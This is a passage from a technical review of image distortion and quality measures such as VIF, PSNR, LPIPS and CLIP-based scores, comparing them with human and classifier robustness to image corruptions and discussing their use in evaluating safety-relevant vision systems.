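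### VIF: how much visible information survives

Testing people on every picture is expensive, so later studies combined human answers with a computed scale. They chose visual information fidelity (VIF), which Sheikh and Bovik proposed in 2006. It is a full-reference measure, and it estimates how much of the information a viewer could extract from the clean picture is still there in the corrupted one:

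1. Split both pictures into bands of detail, from coarse to fine, using wavelets. These are short waves that each cover only a small part of the picture.
2. At each place $i$ in each band, estimate the strength of the clean detail as a variance $s_i^2$.
3. Describe the corruption there as a factor $g_i$ that scales the detail, plus random noise with variance $\sigma_{v,i}^2$.
4. Assume that the viewer's own visual system adds a little noise, with variance $\sigma_n^2$.
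5. Add up the information that gets through, in bits, and divide by the total for the clean picture:

$$\text{VIF}=\frac{\sum_i\log_2\!\left(1+\dfrac{g_i^2s_i^2}{\sigma_{v,i}^2+\sigma_n^2}\right)}{\sum_i\log_2\!\left(1+\dfrac{s_i^2}{\sigma_n^2}\right)}.$$

Here are some values for a single place, with $s^2=400$ and $\sigma_n^2=2$ as illustrative settings:

| Change | $g$ | $\sigma_v^2$ | RMSE | VIF |
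|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness shift of 30, no clipping | 1 | 0 | 30 | 1.00 |
| Contrast raised by half | 1.5 | 0 | 10 | 1.15 |
| Contrast halved | 0.5 | 0 | 10 | 0.74 |
| Blur that leaves 10% of the contrast | 0.1 | 0 | 18 | 0.21 |
| Noise with standard deviation 20 | 1 | 400 | 20 | 0.13 |

The brightness shift has the largest RMSE but loses no information as measured by visual information fidelity (VIF). VIF uses wavelets, which respond to differences between nearby pixels, and a constant shift doesn't change those differences. Raising and halving the contrast have the same RMSE, but raising it gives a VIF above 1, which counts as an improvement.

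The studies below turn VIF into a measure of visual change that runs from 0 (nothing lost) to 1 (no visible information left):

$$\Delta_v=\max(0,\;1-\text{VIF}).$$

### From human answers to a testable requirement

In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) used judgments from about 2,000 online participants to determine how much visual change a vision system should tolerate. They chose eight corruptions using a checklist of hazards for computer vision. For each corruption, they made 1,000 pairs of clean and corrupted ImageNet pictures, with strengths that covered the whole achievable range of $\Delta_v$. Five people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and judged only whether it showed a car.

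Hu and colleagues then sorted the pictures into intervals of $\Delta_v$, smoothed the results and looked for the point where human performance falls significantly below its starting level. They did this for accuracy, which gives a threshold $t_c$, and for how often people gave the same answer to the clean and corrupted versions of a picture, which gives a threshold $t_p$.

| Corruption | $t_c$ (accuracy) | $t_p$ (same answer) |
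|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Shifted colour channels | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

People tolerate a $\Delta_v$ of 0.98 for defocus blur but only 0.48 for colour jitter. VIF alone therefore doesn't put corruptions on a common scale of how hard they make images for people to recognise, so each corruption needs its own threshold. The thresholds also depend on the images. For JPEG compression, $t_c$ is 0.94 on ImageNet and 0.60 on CIFAR-10, whose images are much smaller.

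Each threshold becomes a requirement that a program can check. Let $m_0$ be a model's accuracy on clean pictures and $m_{t_c}$ its accuracy on corrupted pictures with $\Delta_v\le t_c$. Correctness preservation requires

$$m_{t_c}\ge m_0.$$

Prediction preservation does the same for the share of answers that stay unchanged, using very mildly corrupted pictures as the baseline. It needs no labels, so engineers can check it on pictures from their own cameras.

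To allow for chance, Hu and colleagues draw 200 batches of 50 pictures, estimate the loss $\Delta\hat m=\hat m_0-\hat m_{t_c}$ and its standard deviation $\sigma$, and pass the model only if

$$\Delta\hat m+1.645\,\sigma\le 0.$$

All 13 models failed the test, but I don't think this result is very informative, because the test is nearly impossible to pass. With Gaussian noise, ResNet-50 scored 99.53% on clean pictures and 99.08% on corrupted ones, with $\sigma$ at 0.61 points. At that $\sigma$, a model has to score a full percentage point higher on the noisy pictures than on the clean ones, so ResNet-50 would have failed even with 100% on the noisy pictures. A test that allowed a small, stated loss would be more useful.

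The definitions can also be too lenient because, like relative mCE, they can reward a constant classifier. A program that always answers "not a car" meets both requirements exactly if cars are equally common among the clean and the corrupted pictures. If the test pictures came evenly from ImageNet's thousand classes, about ten of which are cars, the program would also be right about 99% of the time. Requiring a minimum accuracy on pictures of cars would rule out such a program.

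The human thresholds depend on the size of the experiment, because a larger experiment can detect smaller drops in accuracy. Suppose people classify 95% of clean pictures correctly. A one-sided test at the 5% level would then detect a drop of about 2.3 percentage points with 250 answers in an interval, and about 0.2 points with 25,000. The tolerated range would shrink as more people took part, even if human vision stayed the same. Fixing the acceptable drop in advance, for example at two points, would avoid this.

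Still, testing only within the range of corruption that humans tolerate can change which model looks best. The LPIPS-based adversarial training of Kireev and colleagues had the highest accuracy of seven models on CIFAR-10-C's JPEG-compressed images, but it came fifth when Hu and colleagues ranked the models by accuracy loss within that range.

### Testing the whole visible range

*Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares people and networks along the entire scale, from $\Delta_v=0$ to $\Delta_v=1$, rather than at one threshold per corruption. The study covers 14 corruptions and 21 models. Its 7,718 online participants gave about 70,000 answers on corrupted pictures and 50,000 on clean ones. As in the experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, they saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and assigned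 it to one of 16 categories.

For each corruption, Shen and colleagues generate test pictures and score a model as follows:

1. Pick a random clean picture and a random strength from the corruption's full range, and apply it. Repeat this 50,000 times.
2. Compute $\Delta_v$ for each result and sort the pictures into 40 bins of equal width.
3. Work out the accuracy in every bin that has enough pictures, and fit a smooth curve $s(v)$ that can only fall as $v$ rises.
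4. Take the area under the curve, which is the average accuracy when every amount of visual change counts equally:

$$\hat R=\int_0^1 s(v)\,dv.$$

A bin with 2,000 pictures gives a more precise estimate than one with 50, but it has no more weight in the average. In ImageNet-C, by contrast, the average depends on where the five severity levels fall.

Shen and colleagues counted a bin as covered if it held at least 20 pictures. Across the nine corruptions they checked, ImageNet-C covered between 33% of the range (motion blur and glass blur) and 59% (brightness), with Gaussian noise at 44%. Their own test sets covered 59% to 100%, with shot noise the lowest.

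For Gaussian noise, ImageNet-C has almost no pictures below $\Delta_v=0.5$, where people barely notice the difference but networks can already lose accuracy. Of two ResNet-50s trained on repainted pictures, one does better on ImageNet-C's noise and the other does better over the full range.

The two human-aware metrics compare a model's curve $s^m$ with the human curve $s^h$. Let $A^h$ and $A^m$ be the areas under the two curves. The human-relative model robustness index (HMRI) measures how much of human performance the model reproduces, and the model robustness superiority index (MRSI) measures how much of the model's performance lies above the human curve:

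$$\text{HMRI}=1-\frac{\int_0^1\max(0,\,s^h(v)-s^m(v))\,dv}{A^h},\qquad \text{MRSI}=\frac{\int_0^1\max(0,\,s^m(v)-s^h(v))\,dv}{A^m}.$$

Suppose people get 90% right up to $\Delta_v=0.8$ and 40% beyond it, while a model gets 80% and 60% over the same ranges. The areas under their accuracy curves are 0.80 for people and 0.76 for the model. People lead by an area of 0.08 in the first range and the model leads by 0.04 in the second, so the HMRI is 0.90 and the MRSI is about 0.05. The model's lead on badly damaged pictures does not raise its HMRI, which reaches 1 only if the model's curve is never below the human curve.

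On Gaussian noise, no model reached an HMRI of 1 for accuracy, but three did for consistency, meaning they kept their original answer at least as often as people did at every $\Delta_v$. These were the largest DINOv2 model, a vision transformer with extra robustness training, and an adversarially trained ConvNeXt. All three were also more accurate than people above a $\Delta_v$ of about 0.85. People's largest leads over the models were on blur.

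Shen and colleagues narrowed the gap by retraining a standard ResNet-50 on only about 12,000 pictures corrupted across the full range. The values for people in this table were calculated from the model's scores using the formulas above.

| Corruption | People, average accuracy (%) | ResNet-50 before (%) | ResNet-50 after (%) | HMRI before | HMRI after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median blur | 84 | 53.2 | 69.4 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
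| Glass blur | 82 | 46.8 | 64.7 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| Frost | 81 | 42.9 | 57.5 | 0.52 | 0.69 |

People's accuracy averages more than 80% over a scale that is supposed to end with no visible information. It stays nearly flat for most of the range and then drops, at around 0.8 for noise, so most of the scale covers pictures that people find easy. This average weights every value of $\Delta_v$ equally, but Shen and colleagues note that other weights may suit a particular use, such as more weight on heavy snow for a system in the Arctic.

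### Reusing human answers for similar corruptions

Human experiments cost far more than running a network, so Shen and colleagues looked for corruptions that could share human data. They drew an 83% confidence band around each human accuracy curve and treated two corruptions as similar if their bands overlapped. They chose 83% because when two independent, equally precise estimates have 83% intervals that just touch, the difference between them is significant at roughly the 5% level.

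This gave one group of four noises (Gaussian, shot, impulse and uniform) and another group of five blurs (defocus, glass, Gaussian, median and a plain averaging blur). Motion blur, frost, brightness and each of two colour changes was in a group of its own.

They also suggest a shortcut for new corruptions. People look at pairs of corrupted pictures and say whether both have the same corruption. If their answers are no better than guessing, the existing data can be reused. This test takes about five minutes, instead of the five and a half hours needed to collect new data. It can miss corruptions that look different but are equally hard to see through, which wastes money but does no other harm. A small experiment is riskier because wide confidence bands overlap easily, so two corruptions may seem equivalent only for lack of data.

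Only the human data can be shared this way; each model still needs testing on every corruption in a group. Models did better on uniform than on Gaussian noise at high $\Delta_v$, and the network that Geirhos and colleagues trained on one type of noise failed on another.

### Brightness, rotation and hidden objects

Visual information fidelity (VIF) handles a plain brightness shift better than root-mean-square error (RMSE) does. In practice, brightening also pushes some pixels to white, which erases detail, and VIF counts that loss. But VIF doesn't distinguish detail lost in the background from detail lost on the object being classified, and brightening a dark picture may make it easier to recognise.

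The measure is unreliable for geometric changes because VIF compares the same place in both pictures. After a 90° rotation, the measured similarity is almost zero and $\Delta_v$ is close to 1, even though people still recognised 78.5% of such pictures in the 2018 experiments. Shen and colleagues therefore restrict their method to pixel-level corruptions, which excludes ImageNet-C's elastic transformation.

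A patch causes the opposite error. If the 80×80 square from the previous section covers the toucan, nobody can see the bird. But if detail is spread evenly over the picture, about 87% of the information remains and $\Delta_v$ is only 0.13, far below every threshold in the table from Hu and colleagues.

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, avoid both problems by leaving out the image measure and building the scale from human accuracy itself. They convert each accuracy $p$ to $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which stretches the ends of the range, and compute

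$$\Delta=\frac{\bar l_d-\bar l_{ud}}{s_{ud}},$$

where $\bar l_d$ and $\bar l_{ud}$ are the averages for distorted and undistorted pictures and $s_{ud}$ is the spread for undistorted ones. Since the denominator is always the same, this in effect ranks conditions by how well people do on them. Rotation is no harder to place than noise.

The 65 distorted conditions, together with the undistorted ones, fell into four groups, from almost undisturbed to extreme. In the extreme group people were only guessing, and Xu and colleagues leave it out when they compare models with people. Convolutional networks make more human-like mistakes than vision transformers on mild distortions, but the reverse is true on strong ones, so an average over all severities would hide the difference. This scale requires new human answers for every new condition, and here each condition had only four participants.

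### When the machine sees better

Human ability is a reasonable minimum standard for classifiers, since a label that people can still work out is recoverable from the image. Classifiers can exceed that standard, as the noise-trained network did on uniform noise.

The 200-millisecond limit makes the minimum lower than it needs to be. Geirhos and colleagues chose it to make the comparison fair, because their networks process a picture in a single pass. That fairness matters less when deciding whether a car should be on the road, because a driver can look for longer and sees the scene move.

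Models have caught up with people on many of these tests. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) reports that the best models matched or exceeded human accuracy over 17 sets of distorted pictures. Li and colleagues tested 19 people on the artificial corruptions of LAION-C, giving them 2.5 seconds per picture. The best model did far better than the best person on stickers, geometric shapes and the brightness checkerboard, and about as well on the other three, although people did better on the strongest vertical lines. This doesn't really contradict the gap that Shen and colleagues found, because they used other corruptions and an HMRI of 1 requires a model to at least match people at every point on the curve.

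A higher average can still hide mistakes that no person would make. Error consistency, written $\kappa$, measures whether two observers fail on the same pictures:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often both are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often that would happen by chance given their accuracies. Li and colleagues found values from 0 to 0.4 between people and models. Take a person who gets 80% right and a model that gets 85%. At $\kappa=0.4$ the model misses about 62 pictures in every thousand that the person gets right, and at $\kappa=0$ it misses 120.

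Where a model beats people on average, I would keep the human requirement but apply it picture by picture, counting the model's mistakes on pictures that every viewer recognised. For pictures that people can't recognise, the target has to be based on what the task requires, and the best accuracy any model has reached on those pictures shows what is achievable. Drivers slow down when they can't see through fog, and a vision system should at least signal when it can't recognise what is ahead, even if no human would have done better.

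## Image quality scores as predictors of classifier accuracy

A car driving through fog has no clean copy of the view ahead, so it would need a no-reference quality score to detect when an image is too poor to classify. Drenkow and Unberath tested whether such scores, most of which are designed to predict how good an image looks to people, also predict when a classifier is right.

### Four scores and three classifiers

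Four image quality scores were computed for all 75 conditions of ImageNet-C: total variation, BRISQUE, ARNIQA and CLIP-IQA. BRISQUE measures how much a picture's pixel statistics differ from those of undamaged photographs. ARNIQA uses a neural network trained to represent kinds and amounts of distortion. CLIP-IQA uses CLIP to compare the picture with phrases such as "good photo" and "bad photo".

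The classifiers were ResNet34, ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B. Each range below covers all three, and the correlations are sizes without signs.

| Score | Rank correlation with accuracy, 75 conditions | AUC, single pictures |
|---|---|---|
| ARNIQA | 0.01–0.13 | 0.50–0.52 |
| Total variation | 0.05–0.15 | 0.48–0.50 |
| BRISQUE | 0.25–0.43 | 0.55–0.57 |
| CLIP-IQA | 0.38–0.43 | 0.57–0.60 |

With 75 points, a correlation has to reach about 0.23 to differ from zero at the 5% level, so ARNIQA and total variation show no significant correlation, and BRISQUE and CLIP-IQA show a weak one. On single pictures, even the best result is not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

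An image quality score can fail to predict accuracy when different corruptions move it in opposite directions. Noise raises total variation and blur lowers it, but both reduce accuracy, so the most recognisable images have intermediate values. Total variation might still be a decent guide to accuracy when noise is the only corruption.

The scores did not include RMSE or any other measure that needs the clean image, so these results don't test RMSE directly. The nearest comparison is the rough check against ResNet-50 with the COCO-Degradation distortions, where RMSE had a correlation of 0.06 with accuracy loss.

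### Independence given the picture

Drenkow and Unberath also give a theoretical reason to expect weak results. In their causal diagram, the image $X$ determines both the quality score $Q$ and the classifier's correctness $M$, and no arrow connects $Q$ and $M$. They derive that $Q$ and $M$ are independent given $X$, and that setting $Q$ to a different value would not change $M$. They take this to suggest that, without further assumptions, conventional scores should not predict performance.

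Both derived statements are true, but they don't support that conclusion. For a fixed picture, the score is a single number and the classifier is either right or wrong. Neither can vary, so they are independent almost by definition, and this would be true even of a score that matched the classifier perfectly.

Prediction depends on how $Q$ and $M$ vary from one picture to the next. The law of total covariance separates the two kinds of variation:

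$$\text{Cov}(Q,M)=\mathbb{E}\left[\text{Cov}(Q,M\mid X)\right]+\text{Cov}\left(\mathbb{E}[Q\mid X],\,\mathbb{E}[M\mid X]\right).$$

The covariance term that holds $X$ fixed is always zero here, but the other term, which compares different pictures, can be large. A quality score can also predict accuracy without affecting it, just as a falling barometer predicts a storm without causing it.

Drenkow and Unberath do say that a relationship can exist, and they draw another diagram in which the score and the classifier use some of the same features $Z$. They argue that these shared features make $Q$ and $M$ dependent even given the picture. But the features are computed from the picture, so fixing the picture fixes them too, and they can't create that dependence. It is still a reasonable hypothesis that a score predicts accuracy better when it responds to the features the classifier uses. This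 has to be tested by experiment, and their experiments support it.

### Another classifier's confidence

A classifier produces one number per label, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities $p_i$ that add up to 1. Drenkow and Unberath used three summaries of this output as quality scores: the highest probability, the highest logit and the entropy $-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$, which is low when one label has most of the probability. All three can be computed without knowing the correct label.

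When one network's score was used to predict whether another network's answers were right or wrong, the rank correlation over conditions rose to between 0.69 and 0.93, and the AUC to between 0.71 and 0.80, according to the full results in the appendix. The main text also describes two separate networks, but its table appears to give results for the same network in both roles.

They then replaced the ImageNet classifier with zero-shot CLIP, which was not trained on the ImageNet task. CLIP measures how similar a picture is to the name of each of the thousand classes. The same three summaries of these similarities had rank correlations of 0.74 to 0.96 with accuracy across conditions. For single pictures, the highest similarity worked best, with an AUC of 0.67 to 0.69.

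Drenkow and Unberath present this as a quality measure that needs no knowledge of the classifier under test. That is fair, but it does need the list of labels, and the label with the highest similarity is the one CLIP predicts, so the score is CLIP's confidence in its prediction.

A more realistic test used collections in which only 1% to 20% of the pictures were corrupted, at levels 1 to 3. CLIP's highest similarity had an average AUC of 0.64, compared with 0.57 for CLIP-IQA, the best conventional score. Because most of the pictures were clean, much of the task was to predict which clean pictures are hard to classify.

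### Strong over conditions, weak on single pictures

Three of the nine zero-shot results look contradictory. Their rank correlations across conditions are above 0.9, but their AUCs are 0.35 to 0.37, so the fitted predictor ranked wrong answers above right ones more than half the time.

The fit probably caused these AUCs to fall below 0.5. Reversing the ranking would turn them into 0.63 to 0.65, so the scores do contain some information about single pictures. Drenkow and Unberath describe converting similarities between −1 and 1 into probabilities over 1,000 classes without rescaling them. The highest probability then can't exceed about 0.7%, and in practice it would hardly vary. A standard fitting program can easily stop at a slope with the wrong sign when its input varies so little. The cross-entropy, a penalty for poor probability estimates, also suggests a problem with the fit, because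 it is practically identical to that of ARNIQA, whose scores contain almost no information about correctness.

Even a correctly fitted score can look excellent over conditions and mediocre on single pictures. Each of the 75 points averages 50,000 pictures, which removes nearly all the differences between one picture and another. Suppose a score ranks the conditions perfectly but gives every picture within a condition the same value. If $p$ and $p'$ are the accuracies in two conditions drawn at random and $\bar p$ is the average accuracy, then

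$$\text{AUC}=\frac12+\frac{\mathbb{E}|p-p'|}{4\,\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}.$$

If the accuracies are spread evenly from 20% to 80%, the average difference between two conditions is 0.2 and the AUC is 0.70. The score's rank correlation is 1, but its AUC within any one condition is 0.5. For example, if a car spent an hour in the same fog, the score would not help identify which images its classifier had labeled correctly.

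A correlation across conditions, however high, therefore does not justify using a score to accept or reject individual pictures. That use requires a test on individual pictures, preferably within one condition, and a check that better scores go with higher accuracy. Drenkow and Unberath ran one test that held the content fixed, by fitting a separate predictor to the 76 versions of each photograph. The zero-shot scores generally did best in that test too.

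They also fitted one predictor per label, and every score then did barely better than chance. Their explanation is that, in their causal diagram, fixing the label and the picture blocks the connection. But pictures with the same label still differ in corruption and severity, so the diagram doesn't imply this result. The same fitting problem may have caused it.

### Agreement with the clean picture

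Researchers have since built quality measures specifically for machines, and most of them try to predict agreement, meaning whether a network gives the same output for the damaged picture as for the clean one. For a classifier, agreement is related to accuracy loss as follows:

$$\text{accuracy loss}=P(\text{right}\to\text{wrong})-P(\text{wrong}\to\text{right}),$$

$$\text{changed answers}=P(\text{right}\to\text{wrong})+P(\text{wrong}\to\text{right})+P(\text{wrong}\to\text{other wrong}).$$

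Accuracy loss can never exceed the share of changed answers. If corruption changes 10 answers in a hundred from right to wrong, 4 from wrong to right and 8 from one wrong label to another, 22 answers change but accuracy falls by only 6 percentage points. High agreement between answers on the clean and corrupted pictures guarantees a small accuracy loss, but the loss can be small or large when agreement is low.

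In *Image Quality Assessment for Machines*, Wang, Zhang and Lin (2025) present MIQD-2.5M, a database of 2.5 million damaged versions of 10,000 photographs, half for classification and half for detection and segmentation. They applied ten corruptions at five levels, setting the level separately for the main object and the background, which gives 250 versions of each photograph. They ran 75 models, including 40 classifiers. For classification, an image's consistency label is the share of classifiers whose prediction is the same as for the undamaged photograph. Its accuracy label is the share that classify it correctly, with more weight for classifiers that do well on undamaged photographs.

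The accuracy label measures accuracy on the corrupted photograph, not the accuracy lost to corruption. A photograph that most classifiers get wrong when it is clean therefore gets a low label even if the corruption has no effect on them. PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS measure only the difference between the clean and corrupted versions, so their scores don't show which photographs were already hard to classify. That probably explains part of their poorer results on this label.

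Li, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Image Quality Assessment: From Human to Machine Preference*, built the Machine Preference Database from 1,000 photographs, screenshots and AI-generated images. They corrupted each image in 30 ways, each at a strength chosen at random from five levels, to make 30,000 pairs of clean and corrupted images. Fifteen multimodal models (which take both images and text) answered questions about the images and captioned them, and fifteen specialised models handled detection, segmentation and matching images with text. Each of the 2.25 million resulting annotations measures how well a model's output for the corrupted image agrees with its output for the clean one.

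Image quality scores for machines depend on the task, though. The rank correlation between scores on two tasks ranges from 0.15, for short answers and retrieval, to 0.74, for multiple-choice questions and captions. An overall quality score averages over these differences, so it may be a poor guide to any one task.

### Pairs with the same PSNR

For *ML-CLIPSim*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2026) made 66 damaged versions of each of 2,000 COCO pictures. To rule out pixel distortion as an explanation for differences in model output, they paired versions of the same picture whose PSNRs differed by at most 0.5 dB, which means their RMSEs differed by no more than about 6%. Each pair's label is the share of seven classification, detection and segmentation models whose output changed less for one version than for the other. The dataset contains 327,241 pairs.

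Their measure compares the clean and the damaged picture inside a fixed CLIP network:

1. Divide both pictures into patches and read off CLIP's features for every patch at each of its 12 layers.
2. Compute how similar the two sets of features are, and average over the patches in each layer.
3. Combine the layers, with one learned weight each for the early, middle and late ones, to get $S_{\text{token}}$.
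4. Compare CLIP's summaries of the two whole pictures to get $S_{\text{global}}$.
5. Mix the two with a learned share $\eta$:

$$S=\eta\,S_{\text{token}}+(1-\eta)\,S_{\text{global}}.$$

Ding and colleagues split the pairs at random into training and test sets, so versions of the same photograph can appear in both. This isn't a serious flaw here because the formula has only four adjustable numbers and can't memorise pictures, as a large trainable network could. They also tested the measure on the Machine Preference Database, which they hadn't used for training.

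### How the older measures compare

The table gives rank correlations with each label. The MIQD-2.5M columns cover classification only, and the column for the Machine Preference Database covers natural photographs. DISTS is similar to LPIPS but also compares texture statistics inside a network. The new measure is Wang and colleagues' RA-MIQA in the MIQD-2.5M columns and ML-CLIPSim in the other two.

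| Measure | MIQD-2.5M, agreement | MIQD-2.5M, correctness | Machine Preference Database, agreement | PSNR-matched pairs, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| SSIM | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.57 (multi-scale) | 0.50 (multi-scale) |
| LPIPS | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| DISTS | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| New measure | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.79 |

PSNR is the weakest predictor in every column. Its correlation of 0.03 on the matched pairs follows from the design, so it isn't evidence against PSNR. Other measures can predict the votes on these pairs, which means that networks broadly agree about which of two equally distorted pictures is worse. In the other columns PSNR was free to vary, and it still predicted little. Its correlations do have the expected sign, unlike those for RMSE and detectors on PASCAL-C, perhaps because each picture counts separately here and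 the mix of corruptions is different.

The advantage of the new measures is less consistent. On the Machine Preference Database, ML-CLIPSim is barely ahead of DISTS, which its designers fitted to human opinions. Li and colleagues conclude that existing quality measures can't accurately capture machine preferences, which is true of PSNR but seems overstated for DISTS.

RA-MIQA does far better than the other methods on MIQD-2.5M, but Wang and colleagues trained it on other photographs with the same ten corruptions and on labels from the same 40 classifiers. The test shows that it can handle new photographs, but not whether it can handle new corruptions or networks. It also transfers poorly between tasks, as the version trained on classification had a rank correlation of only 0.54 with the labels for detection.

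The location of the damage explains much of PSNR's failure on this database. PSNR's rank correlation with a label that combines agreement and correctness is 0.38 when the damage is uniform, but 0.13 when the background is damaged more than the object. RA-MIQA still reaches 0.62 in the latter case. SSIM also predicts performance poorly for some pictures. One uniformly damaged photograph has an SSIM of 0.315, yet nearly all classifiers still get it right. Another has an SSIM of 0.811, but the damage is on the object and detection fails almost completely.

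Network-based distances can have the same problem. LPIPS falls from 0.51 to 0.19 when the damage is mainly in the background. DreamSim may do better, since *Benchmarking Image Similarity Metrics for Novel View Synthesis Applications* reports that DreamSim scores change more when the damage is in the foreground.

### Converting corruptions into amounts of noise

Quality measures have different units, which makes it hard to see whether one of them treats fog as worse than another does. Bhardwaj, Ballé and colleagues (2020), in *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric*, solved this by expressing every corruption as an amount of Gaussian noise:

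1. Apply a corruption at one level to the ImageNet photographs, and compute the measure's average value.
2. Add Gaussian noise to the clean photographs instead, at 40 standard deviations from 0.01 to 0.60 on the 0–1 scale, and compute the average value for each.
3. Find the noise whose average comes closest to the corruption's. Its standard deviation is the corruption's noise equivalent under that measure.

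As a check, the value measured for the Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C should equal the noise's standard deviation, and it did for all the measures tested.

"An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric" compared LPIPS, multi-scale SSIM and its own measure, PIM, which learns from neighbouring video frames without labels or human ratings. LPIPS gave fog a smaller noise equivalent than the other two. Multi-scale SSIM gave zooming in a large noise equivalent because, like SSIM, it is sensitive to movement.

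Bhardwaj and colleagues consider it a flaw that LPIPS scores fog as a small change, since people notice even the mildest fog at a glance. They suspect that LPIPS is insensitive to fog because it uses a classifier, and a classifier should ignore changes in lighting. This insensitivity is useful for predicting accuracy. Fog harms ResNet-50 less than noise does, so a measure that scores fog as a small change will rank the two more accurately.

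The method also works with accuracy in place of a quality measure. In the OpticsBench experiments, DenseNet-161 classified 59.7% of pictures correctly with level 4 brightening and 59.1% with level 1 Gaussian noise. This brightening is therefore equivalent to noise with a standard deviation of just under 0.08 when matched by accuracy, but about 0.37, nearly the strongest noise in the benchmark, when matched by RMSE using the COCO measurements. The two values are approximate because they come from different photographs, but the second is more than four times the first.

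Noise equivalents show which corruptions a measure penalizes most, but they don't show which measure is right. Bhardwaj and colleagues call their comparison inconclusive. They also didn't test PIM against classifier accuracy, so it remains unknown how well a measure trained without classification labels would predict accuracy.

### Prediction against independence

In Drenkow and Unberath's results, the scores rank by how close they are to the network under test. For both kinds of classifier confidence, the table uses the highest probability.

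| Source of the score | AUC, single pictures | Rank correlation, 75 conditions |
|---|---|---|
| The tested network itself | 0.81–0.85 | 0.73–0.98 |
| Another ImageNet classifier | 0.72–0.80 | 0.80–0.93 |
| Zero-shot CLIP, highest similarity | 0.67–0.69 | 0.74–0.82 |
| Four conventional scores | 0.48–0.60 | 0.01–0.43 |

On single pictures, the AUC falls with each step away from the tested network, so the network's own confidence best predicted which pictures it would miss. Across conditions, the pattern is less consistent. The confidence of ResNet34, a weaker network, has a rank correlation of 0.90 with Swin-B's accuracy, compared with 0.73 for Swin-B's own confidence, possibly because Swin-B stays confident under some corruptions that it handles badly. A different classifier's confidence can therefore be a better predictor of which conditions are hard.

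The MIQD-2.5M results support the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues repeatedly divided their classifiers into two groups and computed the accuracy labels from each group separately. The rank correlation between the groups averaged 0.91, far above the 0.66 that RA-MIQA reached. The accuracy of a few other classifiers on labelled test pictures therefore predicts difficulty much better than any quality measure they tried, but obtaining it requires testing those classifiers directly.

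However, similar networks can fail on the same images. *AQuA* (Paul, Drolia and colleagues, 2021) shows a photograph with barely visible motion blur that ResNet-101 mislabels with 41.6% confidence, which is high for a choice among a thousand classes. A confidence threshold could let that mistake through, whether the confidence comes from ResNet-101 or from another network with the same weakness.

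Paul and colleagues trained an image quality score to predict the drop in a classifier's confidence in the correct label plus the drop in that label's rank, averaged over several classifiers. The model that computes the score uses only the early layers of a classifier, which respond to edges and simple patterns and don't identify objects. It is therefore less like a complete classifier, although its training target still comes from classifiers. Computing the score takes 14 milliseconds per video frame. Discarding the frames it rated as poor cut false matches in a face-recognition system by 17%, about three times the reduction with BRISQUE.

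A quality score's dependence on a network matters most when someone uses the score to decide whether the image or the classifier caused an error. Networks with standard training do badly on noise, so a score based on their confidence will be very low for noisy images. A developer who removed low-scoring images from a test would remove many of the failures the test should reveal, including images that people recognise easily and that a noise-trained network classifies correctly. RMSE can't have this bias because it doesn't depend on a network, but for the same reason it can't predict which images the classifier will get wrong.

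Drenkow, Paul and colleagues (2026) take an approach that doesn't use a quality score. In *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness*, they examine how sensitive a network is to the causes of poor images, such as the environment, the sensor and later processing. They point out that several of these causes often act at once in real use, so results from testing one distortion at a time don't transfer easily. Such an audit describes the conditions independently of the network and measures the network's errors directly, but it requires running the network under every combination of causes that matters.

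## Distortion measures in the evaluation of safety-relevant systems

The developers of a vision system for a car, a drone or a factory robot could use a distortion measure in four ways, each with its own demands:

| Use | What the measure has to do |
|---|---|
| Stating which images the system must handle | Separate usable images from hopeless ones, whatever the corruption |
| Choosing how strong to make a test | Rise with the strength of each corruption |
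| Triggering a fallback during operation | Predict failure on the current image, without a clean copy |
| Arguing that the failure rate is acceptable | Predict how often this model fails in each condition |

RMSE and PSNR are usually adequate for choosing test strengths, because the developers then run the model on the test images and count its mistakes. Making level 3 of fog as hard as level 3 of blur also requires a measure that ranks different corruptions correctly. Neither RMSE nor PSNR can trigger a fallback, because both need the clean image, which a system in operation doesn't have. Arguing about failure rates demands the most from a distortion measure, because even a perfect ranking of conditions doesn't show how often the system fails in any of them.

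### A limit of 20 dB

Suppose a developer declares that a system only has to work on images with a PSNR of at least 20 dB, which means an RMSE of at most 25.5. The average PSNR values that Becker and colleagues measured on COCO show which ImageNet-C settings fall within this limit:

| Corruption | Levels within the limit |
|---|---|
| Defocus blur, glass blur, pixelation, JPEG | 1 to 5 |
| Motion blur | 1 to 3 |
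| Gaussian noise, shot noise, brightness | 1 |
| Impulse noise, zoom blur, snow, frost, fog, contrast, elastic transformation | None |

The limit admits 26 of the 75 settings, including some that do more harm than settings it excludes. Level 5 pixelation is well within the limit at 23.5 dB and level 5 fog is far outside it at 11.8 dB, but both detectors in the earlier COCO comparison, which probably used level 5, scored far higher in fog than with pixelation. The same problem occurs with classifiers, since the limit admits level 3 defocus and excludes level 4 brightening, which harmed DenseNet-161 much less.

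If a developer used a limit on pixel distortion to decide when a system should operate, the system would keep running behind a badly defocused lens and shut down in simulated fog that it could handle. If the developer used the limit to choose test images, the tests would exclude fog, and the developer would have no evidence about a condition that cars will meet on the road.

Changing the limit doesn't help. A limit low enough to admit level 5 fog also admits every level of blur and pixelation, and Gaussian noise up to level 4. A limit just high enough to exclude level 5 pixelation also excludes every level of noise, weather, brightness and contrast changes.

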